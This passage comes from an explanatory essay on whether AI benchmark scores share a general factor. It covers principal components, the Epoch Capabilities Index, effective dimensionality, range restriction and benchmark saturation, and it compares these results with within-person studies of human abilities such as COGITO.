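The gap between 66% and 75%, for example, may come entirely from the difference in method. The average correlation that Ilić and Gignac report implies that the first principal component of their table captures at least 75% of the variance. Their general factor accounts for less because the bifactor model assigns some of the overlap between the reading and knowledge tests to the group factor.

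Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight tasks in Danish, including questions from the Danish citizenship test. The first principal component captured 75% of the variance, but their headline result is that one factor explains 95%. No single dimension can capture more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% must be a share of something else, most likely the variance that the tasks have in common.

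The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component captures 62.5% with four tests but only 51% with forty. Unreliable tests lower the share, and near-duplicate tests raise it. The choice of models can also change it, as Krakauer's work and a study called BenchScope show, so a reported percentage means little without details of both the tests and the models.

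### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles a factor score but rests on a different calculation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

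If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the slope sets how steep the curve is. Psychometricians use a similar formula for single questions, but this one applies to the average score on a whole benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%). A model with an index of 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI (72%) than on WeirdML (59%).

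A component of standardised scores cannot give these predictions by itself, because standardising removes each benchmark's average and spread. The index keeps this information in the difficulties and slopes. In the invented table with scores of 90, 70, 8 and 4, tasks C and D would get high difficulties, so the index would predict low scores on them even for the best model.

The method also doesn't need a full table of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the known ones. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test puts both models on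 the same scale, so researchers can compare the easy test with the hard one even though no model took both.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The current version uses 41 benchmarks and gives each model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since a score near either end shows only that the test was far too hard or far too easy.

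### What the index adds for a single model

The index partly answers the complaint that a factor gives no information about single models. Anyone who knows a model's index can work out which benchmarks it should do badly on, and roughly how badly. This prediction applies to one model but is based on the results of others, much as a doctor's chart uses data from other children to give the expected weight for a child of a given height. Two models with the same index therefore always have the same expected profile of scores.

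The predictions fit real scores well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. However, these scores were also used to fit the curves, so the figures do not show how well the method would predict new ones. The figures also describe differences between models on one benchmark, and a good fit there does not guarantee that the curves predict a particular model's highs and lows across benchmarks.

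Some models' scores differ from the formula's predictions in a consistent direction. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The formula has no term for this kind of specialisation, so it appears as prediction error.

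Epoch AI now reports some of these departures separately. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one field. For example, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most Claude models were above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap was less than a point for two recent Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

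Epoch AI measures difficulty by how AI models perform, so the expected profile includes any weakness that they all share. Opus 4.7 may therefore not be equally good at mathematics and everything else by human standards.

The general index is harder to apply to tasks its benchmarks don't cover. It includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build an index for that field. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index despite being very capable in its own domain.

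The index sometimes predicts performance on other tests. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with both measures and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. But the time-horizon tasks were mostly about software, which the index already covers well.

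Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves finding the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. People solve about 81% of these puzzles. GPT-5 solved 39 of 140 (28%), and Qwen3-VL, an open model, solved 69 (49%). Across the ten models, puzzle scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and a score that combined the puzzles with tests of spatial memory and of switching between rules had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. Still, nobody could have used the general factor to predict which of these models would be best at the puzzles.

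Training on one kind of task can also make the index misleading. Suppose a developer trains a model only on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and its ARC-AGI score jumps. When Epoch AI updates the index, the model's estimated capability will rise a little. The formula raises all expected scores when capability rises, so the model's expected scores on law, programming and everything else will also go up, even though it may not have improved at any of them.

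### Consistent rankings and redundant benchmarks

Comparisons of many models are good at showing whether different tests rank them in the same order. So far, the tests mostly do, which helps people choose between models and justifies a rough overall ranking on a leaderboard. These comparisons can also show that a benchmark is redundant. Among the 591 models Ilić and Gignac studied, scores on a test of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with scores on a test of health knowledge, so one of the two tests would have been enough to rank those models.

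A hospital would still want the health test, because a developer could easily produce an exception by training a model heavily on law and leaving out medicine, and only the health test would reveal it.

The correlation doesn't show that any of the models has enough medical knowledge, either. The index gives expected scores, which can help someone judge breadth, but only across the benchmarks it includes. None of these factor analyses measures evenness, because they don't compare the models' scores with human performance or any other common scale.

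Transfer is even harder to infer from these studies, because they compare different models rather than following one model through a change. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning (extra training to make a model follow requests) correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with language modelling. They suggest that a change that improves one ability might harm another.

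A correlation between language modelling and reasoning across many models can describe particular models poorly. The paper's table includes several versions of GPT-3 alongside instruction-tuned models of the same size. At the smallest size, the tuned model was far worse at language modelling (−4.00 against −0.51, in standard deviations) and no better at reasoning. At the largest size, the newest tuned model was slightly better at language modelling (0.47 against 0.13) and far better at reasoning (3.58 against −0.02). The models in each pair may differ in more than instruction tuning, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect.

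## How the general factor changes with the set of models

Adding a model to a leaderboard or removing one doesn't change what the other models can do, so it shouldn't change a measure of their breadth either. The number of tasks a model passes stays the same, as long as the pass marks are fixed. But the strength of the general factor usually changes with the set of models, sometimes by a lot, so it can't measure any one model's breadth.

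In Krakauer's data, the first principal component captured 93% of the variance across 22 models on four benchmarks, which covered knowledge, arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming. It captured 64% across the four newest of those models, whose scores were the same in both analyses.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a statistic called effective dimensionality (ED) to estimate how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains. They subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and split the remaining variance into components. They don't normally divide by the standard deviation, so a benchmark with widely spread scores counts for more. Each component has a singular value σ, whose square is proportional to the variance that the component captures. The formula is

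ED = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

This is the same as squaring each component's share of the variance, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If one component captures all the variance, ED is 1. If six components capture a sixth each, the squares add up to 6 × 1/36, or 1/6, so ED is 6.

Sha and Zhao applied the formula to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 open models by six benchmark scores. The first component captured 75.6% of the variance, which contributes 0.57 to the sum of squares. The other five components add about 0.03 in total, so ED is about 1/0.60, or 1.66. Two of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), had a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02.

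So the six scores ranked these models in fairly similar ways. When Sha and Zhao repeated the calculation in seven subgroups, such as single model families and size ranges, ED varied between 1.49 and 2.20. ED can vary much more when it is calculated from individual tasks. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, cutting the sample from 153 models to 10 lowered ED from 29 to 7. Part of that drop was inevitable, because ten models can differ in at most nine independent ways. ED also tends to be too high when each task is scored only as a pass or a fail. In simulations, it overestimated the true number of dimensions by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Sha and Zhao therefore recommend ED for spotting redundant benchmarks in a given sample, but warn against reading it as a count of skills.

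Even with an ED of 1.66, no model was best at everything. The model with the highest equal-weight average ranked 441st on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, though that was still in the top tenth. It also lost first place overall in 38% of the 10,000 random sets of weights that Sha and Zhao drew for the six benchmarks.

### A correlation that changes sign

The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models, the rank correlation between MATH and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, was about +0.5. In a subset of 188 models, it was −0.64. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively in the full sample, but six correlated negatively in the subset.

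Sha and Zhao describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in a whole group reverses inside its subgroups. Here is an invented example with two small models and two large ones:

| Model | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Small 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Large 1 | 50 | 70 |
| Large 2 | 60 | 60 |

Of the two small models, the one that is better at MATH is worse at MuSR, and the same is true of the two large ones. The correlation across all four models is still +0.88, because both large models beat both small ones on both tests. The whole table is therefore useful for judging whether a larger model will do better on both tests, but choosing between two models of the same size calls for a comparison within that size.

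In the real data, size can explain only part of the reversal. A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its network. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, so including small models along with large ones raises the correlation. The subset had few small models, since 161 of its 188 models had at least 14 billion parameters. Sha and Zhao controlled for size in the full sample, using the 3,502 models whose size they could find, and the correlation was still +0.32. It should have turned negative if size were the whole explanation. In the subset, controlling for size barely changed the correlation, from −0.635 to −0.625.

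Something else about the 188 models must matter. They were the models with public scores on every subtask, and well-known models were over-represented. Perhaps the subset mixed model families trained heavily on mathematics with families trained more on other things. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or training style played a part, but did not test which.

The reversal also affects how useful an average score is. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r)/2). With the correlation of −0.64, the limit is 0.42, so any ranking of the 188 models by such an average would poorly predict scores on at least one of the two tests. With +0.5, the limit is 0.87.

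### Controlling for size and release date

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined how much of the positive manifold comes from model size. It used the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of code would draw. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

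For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He then subtracted the predicted score from the actual score to get a residual, which measures how much better or worse the model did than expected for its size. The average correlation between residuals for different subtasks was 0.48, and a few of the correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the variance along the first dimension, fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

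Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor in this sample, but a good deal remains. The curves fitted some tasks better than others, with size explaining 52% of the variance on a task about humorous edits to names and only 12% on a logic task about who is lying.

Kearns regards the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for network size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. When he included size and allowed for curved relationships, he got two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But it isn't obvious that size should be removed. If bigger networks gain a broad ability, size is one of its causes, and subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the analyst wanted to measure. Alternatively, developers may just give bigger networks more training data of every kind, in which case size makes unrelated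 scores rise together, as in the "contingent" world. The correlations of 0.64 and 0.48 are compatible with both explanations.

Many leading developers no longer publish parameter counts, so some researchers control for release date instead. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. The time trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

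Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment with much newer models. The study used July 2026 data from Artificial Analysis on 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance. In a separate factor analysis, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be large or zero.

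Zhu's result also depended on what he counted as a model. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89, and the first factor's share before date adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer also divided his models by release date and analysed each group separately, with the same four benchmarks throughout.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
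|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He interprets this as the general factor rising and then falling. In the second period, he says, every lab was improving its models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, so models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. The labs then began to specialise, for example in code or in models that reason at length before answering.

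The fall from 92% to 64% is the most striking result in the table, but also the least secure. Four models and four benchmarks are too little data for parallel analysis (the comparison with random tables), and Krakauer says that the apparent second factor in the last period cannot be confirmed statistically. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture about 60% of the variance on average, which is hardly distinguishable from 64%.

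The evidence for a general factor is stronger in the second and third periods. Parallel analysis supported one factor in each, and it didn't support a second factor in any sample that Krakauer could test. He argues that the decline between these two periods is real, because models released within a few months of each other have little time trend to inflate their correlations. He may be right, but samples of seven and eight models are too small to show it. The average correlation was 0.90 in the second period and 0.73 in the third, and a single correlation of 0.73 from seven models has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes 0.90.

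Pooling all the models hides any recent change. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%, because the large gap between old and new models kept the correlations high. Zhu's figure of 79.4% for a 2026 sample is not evidence of a continuing collapse, though he used other benchmarks and a different mix of models.

### Range restriction

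A factor can also weaken simply because the models in the sample are closer together. Statisticians call this range restriction. Here are eight invented models:

| Model | Maths | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 |
| 6 | 60 | 45 |
| 7 | 70 | 55 |
| 8 | 80 | 95 |

Every model's law score is 15 points above or below its maths score, so the weak models are as uneven as the strong ones. The correlation between the two scores is 0.84 across all eight models but only 0.60 across the best four.

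In this table, the squared correlation is the variance of the maths scores divided by that variance plus 225 (15 squared). For all eight models, the maths variance is 525, so the squared correlation is 525/750, or 0.70, and the correlation is 0.84. For the best four, the maths variance is only 125, so the squared correlation is 125/350, or 0.36, and the correlation is 0.60. The correlation fell because the overall differences between models shrank while the 15-point differences stayed the same, so the 15-point differences made up more of the remaining variation.

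With two tests, the first component's share is (1 + r)/2, so it falls from 92% to 80%. These figures happen to match the shares in Krakauer's second and third periods, even though the models in this example have not specialised at all. The share in his data could also have fallen without specialisation, because average performance on his five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, which left less room for scores to differ.

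Range restriction affects many comparisons of AI models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small sample of questions agreed with the full benchmark more often when the models being compared were further apart. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) looked at very recent models, most of them released in October or November 2026. It used eight benchmarks to predict which of two models would win on a ninth, taking pairs from the upper half of the ranking that were within three places of each other. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only four benchmarks they were right 69% of the time, so doubling the number of benchmarks did little to improve predictions for models this close together.

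### Why the factor might weaken among the best models

If a careful study with enough models found a weaker general factor among frontier models, this could be because they had all become broad and differed only in small, unrelated ways, as in the earlier table of broad models with no general factor.

Alternatively, the models may have specialised. If the law scores of the best four models above differed from their maths scores by 20 points instead of 15, the correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.49. The weaker factor would then reflect narrower models, or at least less even ones.

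Some evidence suggests that the strongest models are more varied. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and computed ED for 500 models at a time. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the leading developers were using different training methods. But grouping models by average score itself lowers the correlations between benchmarks, because if two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on one benchmark must score lower on another. This could affect some groups more than others, depending on how similar the models' averages are within each group.

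Krakauer's evidence for specialisation has a related problem. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and he concluded that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. However, the first component was close to a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting it leaves residuals that add up to nearly zero for each model, so they must correlate negatively on average. For five residuals with equal variance, the average correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs may reflect real groups of skills, though the sample included only 19 models.

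The factor could also weaken because the benchmarks had reached their ceiling. Once most models score 98% on a test, the remaining differences come mainly from luck and faulty questions, and there is no reason to expect these to correlate with anything. Lin and Lin show how unreliable such differences can be. They compared pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on a set of mathematics competitions and differed by one correct answer out of 180. In a second batch of answers to the same questions, the order reversed in 8 of 32 cases.

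Ceilings are common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separated the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation.

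Akhtar and colleagues deliberately use a large standard error so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. They calculate it from the square root of the number of questions, which treats 400 questions as if they were 20. If the top score on such a benchmark were 95% and the fifth 93%, the index would be 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. With the usual standard error, it would be only 0.24. The index is also high if the five best models all score near 40%, but they call that stagnation because there is plenty of room to improve.

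Ceilings can also make a dimension count too low. On SWE-bench Verified, ED fell by 28% as the average share of problems that AI systems solved rose from 25% to 66%, as if the systems were becoming more alike. Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis on the 70 problems whose variance had changed little, and the trend disappeared.

A table of correlations is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The most direct check for a ceiling is to give the same models harder tests of the same skills. If the gaps between models reappear and the correlations recover, the old tests were too easy. If the models had specialised, each would keep its particular strengths on new questions, and the interactions between model and task would have grown in points, not just as a share of the shrinking total variation in scores. If the models had all become broad, they would score well, with only small gaps between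 them, on a wide range of tests that still left room for higher scores.

Comparing older and newer models on the same tests would also help. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this by splitting 53 models at October 2024 and recomputing every statistic for each group. A fair comparison would need similar numbers of models in the two groups and a similar spread of overall ability, because otherwise range restriction alone could produce a difference.

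## Repeated testing of the same people

Leaderboard studies calculate correlations only across models. Psychologists can instead study one person by giving her the same tasks on many days and correlating her scores on them across those days.

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, pictures the data as a box, an idea he takes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell. The box's three edges list people, tasks and occasions. A score matrix is a slice through this box, with many people, many tasks and one occasion. A slice in another direction has one person, the same tasks and many occasions. The same factor analysis can be run on both slices, but the results may differ.

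Some theories predict that between-person and within-person structures will agree. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures*, take the example of a single "mental energy" behind all abilities, an idea they trace to Spearman. If this energy varies from day to day, a person who has more of it on Monday than on Tuesday should do better on Monday at numerical, verbal and visual tests.

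### The conditions for ergodicity

Ergodicity is the condition under which variation between individuals and variation within one individual over time have the same structure. Molenaar, who brought the idea into psychology from physics, gives two requirements for scores that follow bell curves. First, everyone must have the same structure. In a factor analysis, this means the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same correlations between factors and the same amount of measurement error on each test. Second, the structure must not change over time, so averages, variances and covariances (correlations before adjusting for how widely the scores spread) must stay constant. Learning breaks the second requirement because practice raises the averages.

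Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, point out that everyone must also have the same average over time. This is false for abilities. To see how much it matters, suppose that people's long-run averages on two tests have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.70, and that each person's daily scores vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. That amount of daily variation is realistic, since Vaughan and Birney (2023), in *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise*, cite a median ratio of within-person to between-person variability of 0.54 on tasks such as vocabulary and inductive reasoning.

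If the daily ups and downs on the two tests are unrelated, the correlation across people on any one day is 70/125, or 0.56. If they instead correlate at −0.70 within every person, so that a good day on one test is usually a bad day on the other, the correlation across people falls only to 52.5/125, or 0.42. There could therefore be a positive manifold between people even if everyone's abilities trade off from day to day.

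Molenaar concludes that if either of his requirements fails, the results from the two slices have no lawful relation. Voelkle and colleagues agree that real data will almost never meet the requirements in full, but they think researchers can still learn something about one slice from the other. For example, trembling is a sign of anxiety in most people but not in a patient with Parkinson's disease, and sweating is a poor sign of it on a hot day. An analyst who accounts for the illness and the weather may find that anxiety has the same structure between people and within each of them.

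*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes a way to split the variation into a part that appears only between people, a part that appears only within them, and a part common to both. In its example of a contest with four sports, general fitness mainly explains why some athletes do better than others, while going all out in the first sport and being tired for the other three mainly explains why the same athlete's results differ from day to day.

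### A simple factor from dissimilar people

Ordinary test data are poor evidence of whether everyone has the same structure. *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (2003) reports simulations in which each person followed their own model, with one factor behind one person's scores, two behind another's, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people at a single time extremely well. Borsboom and colleagues cite these simulations to argue against assuming that a group's factors apply to each of its members.

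A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a coin toss for each person and each test decides whether alertness affects that person's score on that test. Where it does, one extra unit of alertness adds one unit to the score. For any two tests, alertness affects both in a quarter of the people. If alertness has a variance of 1, the covariance between any two tests is therefore 0.25. A model in which every test has a loading of 0.5 for everyone gives exactly the same covariances, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. It would fit perfectly, although nobody has a loading of 0.5 on any test. With ten tests, alertness would affect all ten in only about one person in a thousand.

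Simulations and invented cases can't show how much real people differ, though. Finding that out takes a lot of testing.

### The COGITO study

Schmiedek and colleagues did this testing in a study called COGITO, with 101 young adults aged 20 to 31. Each participant worked on the nine tasks in about 100 daily sessions. Participants took an average of 197 days to complete the sessions, and each earned between 1,450 and 1,950 euros. Another 19 people completed the initial tests but dropped out before the end.

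Three of the tasks measured perceptual speed, for example by having people judge whether two strings of digits were identical. Three measured episodic memory, such as recalling a list of 36 nouns in order. The other three measured working memory. In one of them, people had to hold four digits in mind while adding to and subtracting from them.

The memory tasks could not be too easy or too hard for anyone, because scores stuck at the top or bottom cannot vary. The researchers therefore used a pretest to set how long each person saw the material. Everyone also did these tasks at all the available speeds, both at the pretest and at the end. This let the researchers compare each participant's correlation matrix across days with the correlation matrix across people at the same speeds.

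They measured the distance between two matrices by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information that an analyst loses by describing data with one distribution when the data follow another. They added up the losses in both directions. For just two tasks, which correlate at r in one matrix and s in the other, the sum is

2(1 − rs)/(1 − r²) + 2(1 − rs)/(1 − s²) − 4

The divergence is zero when r equals s. It is about 0.55 for a change from 0.05 to 0.50 and about 8.2 for a change from 0.50 to 0.95, so it is far more sensitive to differences between correlations near 1.

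The distance between a participant's own matrix and the matching between-person matrix averaged 5.90. For comparison, Schmiedek and colleagues altered the average between-person matrix in two ways. Setting every correlation between different abilities to zero, as if speed, episodic memory and working memory were independent, moved it by 0.80. Making the three abilities perfectly correlated, as if there were only one, moved it by 11.36.

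The average divergence of 5.90, which they describe as right in between, doesn't put the average person halfway between three abilities and one, because the two reference values are distances in opposite directions from the same starting point. The first is small because the abilities overlapped little to begin with. Their loadings on the general factor were 0.27 for speed, 0.54 for episodic memory and 1.00 for working memory, which implies correlations of only 0.15, 0.27 and 0.54 between them. Deleting the overlap would therefore account for only a small part of a typical participant's distance from the group. One participant with a nearly average divergence (5.95) had higher correlations than the group between speed and working memory tasks, and lower ones among the episodic memory tasks.

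Some of the average divergence of 5.90 is noise, because a hundred days is a limited sample. If participants had shared the group's structure, the average would have been about 0.85. No participant's 95% interval included 0.85. The interval was 1.93 to 4.03 for the person closest to the group and 12.24 to 24.21 for the person furthest from it. Participants also differed from one another, by 6.84 on average.

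### Practice and the general factor

To see how general the first component was, the researchers added up its nine weights. The squares of the weights must total one, so nine equal weights would be a third each and add up to 3. The sum was 2.93 between people but averaged 2.08 within them. Inside one person, then, the first component often depended heavily on some tasks and little, or even negatively, on others. (This sum shows how evenly the tasks contribute to the component, not how much variance it captures.)

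Practice accounts for part of the within-person figure. Two tasks will correlate across days if a person improves at both over six months, just as two benchmarks will correlate if developers keep improving on both. The researchers smoothed each person's scores into a trend and subtracted it, leaving the short-term fluctuations. The sum of the weights then fell to 1.06. The average divergence between participants fell to 3.01, but their average divergence from the group barely fell, to 5.67. The trend followed the scores so closely that subtracting it also removed much of the effect of a good or bad fortnight, so 1.06 describes only quick fluctuations.

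In the average of all the participants' matrices, however, speed had a loading of 0.55 on the general factor and episodic memory had one of 0.71 before the trends were removed. Both are higher than the corresponding loadings between people. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that abilities are more strongly correlated within a person than across people. Averaging hides how individuals differ, much as in the coin-tossing example.

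The researchers also tested whether the between-person correlations could predict one person's daily scores. They predicted each score from the same person's scores on the other eight tasks that day, using equations based on that person's own correlations, the average within-person correlations or the between-person correlations. The person's own equations worked best and the between-person ones worst. After they removed the trends, the between-person equations predicted scores on almost all tasks no better than guessing the person's usual score every day. The order was reversed for predicting which people would do well at a task.

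### How far the finding reaches

The participants were young adults, and practice changed what some of the tasks measured. The speed tasks correlated at 0.58 with a paper-and-pencil test of speed at the start, but only at 0.28 by the end. The between-person matrices also changed by an average of 4.15 from pretest to posttest, which is large compared with the difference of 5.90 between the between-person and within-person matrices. This shift doesn't account for the main result, because the within-person matrices were even further from the posttest ones (9.77).

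Daily fluctuations can also be small, which makes any structure in them harder to detect. The team had found reliable differences between days on all nine tasks, but after the trends were removed, some working memory tasks loaded as weakly as 0.16 on their own ability factor.

Even a clear within-person correlation does not establish its cause. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* suggests that a negative correlation is a sign that tasks compete for a limited resource, and a positive one is a sign of a common factor. But the common factor could be a distraction in the room. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that on stressful days, people may keep up their effort on tasks they like and put less into the others, but they had no task-by-task data on mood or motivation to check this.

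Other research supports the general point more than the specific result. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports an analysis by Fisher and colleagues of six samples, in which fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people. Within individuals the correlation varied, and in a few it was negative, as if fear made them more likely to approach. A smartphone study of cognitive tasks, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples*, gave the full-length versions of its tests only once, so it could not check for different loadings within persons. The evidence on the structure of abilities within a person still comes largely from COGITO's 101 participants.

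### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues sort psychological constructs by how they relate to individuals. A locally homogeneous construct has the same structure within each person as between people. Arousal may be an example, if people differ from one another in the same way that each person differs from one hour to the next. A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure between people but different structures within different people. Distress might be a single dimension in some people and several in others. A locally irrelevant construct produces differences between people but not variation within a person. Very stable traits are locally irrelevant because a person's repeated scores on them vary mostly through error and so have no common structure.

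Borsboom and colleagues found it slightly embarrassing that psychologists could not say how to classify intelligence. COGITO suggests that whatever makes these nine tasks vary together from day to day is locally heterogeneous. But most psychologists think of intelligence as a stable level, which could be locally irrelevant and still have a single biological cause. COGITO can't rule out that some fixed feature of the brain puts one person ahead of another on every task, every day, without affecting the daily correlations within either person.

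The opposite is also possible. Schmiedek and colleagues note that people might do better on one task at the expense of another on some days, and the reverse on other days, while slowly improving at both. Each person's daily scores on the two tasks would then be negatively correlated, but people who had learned more would be better at both. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating such theories formally, so that researchers can work out which patterns to expect at each level.

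### What could replace days for a model

COGITO's results can't be used to tell whether anyone's abilities are even. Vaughan and Birney distinguish a person's profile, which is the differences between their abilities on a single occasion, from differences in one ability across occasions. COGITO's correlations use only the second kind of difference, because they compare each score with the person's own average on that task. Someone with a superb memory and very slow reactions could have the same correlation matrix as someone who was average at both. The researchers also matched the difficulty of the memory tasks to each person, which would have flattened the profiles anyway.

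The method is also difficult to apply to AI because a model whose network stays fixed doesn't vary from day to day as a person does. A tester has to vary something else, and the meaning of the correlations depends on that choice.

Repeated runs of a model are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for testing a person on different days. Suppose a tester gives one model a maths test and a law test a hundred times each, in separate sessions. The scores will vary if the model chooses its words partly at random. But nothing connects the tenth maths run with the tenth law run, whereas a person takes both tests after the same night's sleep. The expected correlation between the maths and law scores is therefore zero, however general the model is. Variation between runs can represent measurement error, or the variation in one person's answers to the same question asked many times.

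Repeated runs also help to check whether a factor found across models comes from differences between the models or from variation between runs of the same model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this with a questionnaire about the models' own traits rather than their abilities. It found five factors, including deference and verbosity. Averaging 15 runs of each model into a single row left the factors almost unchanged, and 218 of the 240 items stayed with the same factor. The factors therefore reflect differences between models. Finding the structure within a model would require subtracting each model's average and analysing what was left.

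Changing the prompt is closer to testing a person on a different day. A tester could write fifty sets of instructions, some terse, some encouraging and some full of irrelevant text, and use every set with every task. Each set would then affect the scores on all the tasks, much as a person's mood or a noisy room affects all the tests taken that day. But the tester chooses the prompts, and including a few very confusing ones would lower scores on all the tasks together and produce a strong factor, just as adding one very weak model to a group of good ones does when comparing models.

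Reasoning budgets, which limit how long a model may work before answering, resemble time pressure or effort. Scores on many tasks may rise together as the budget grows, but each task could be benefiting for its own reasons, as with the practice trends in COGITO. A model with only four or five settings also gives too few data points to separate a trend from anything else. It would be more informative to compare how much each task gains, and whether the same tasks gain most in every model.

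Testing a model at successive training checkpoints is analogous to testing a person repeatedly during development or long practice. Training is meant to change the network between checkpoints, so the scores mostly reflect a trend and don't meet the requirement of no change over time. Only a training experiment can show whether progress on one task helped with another.

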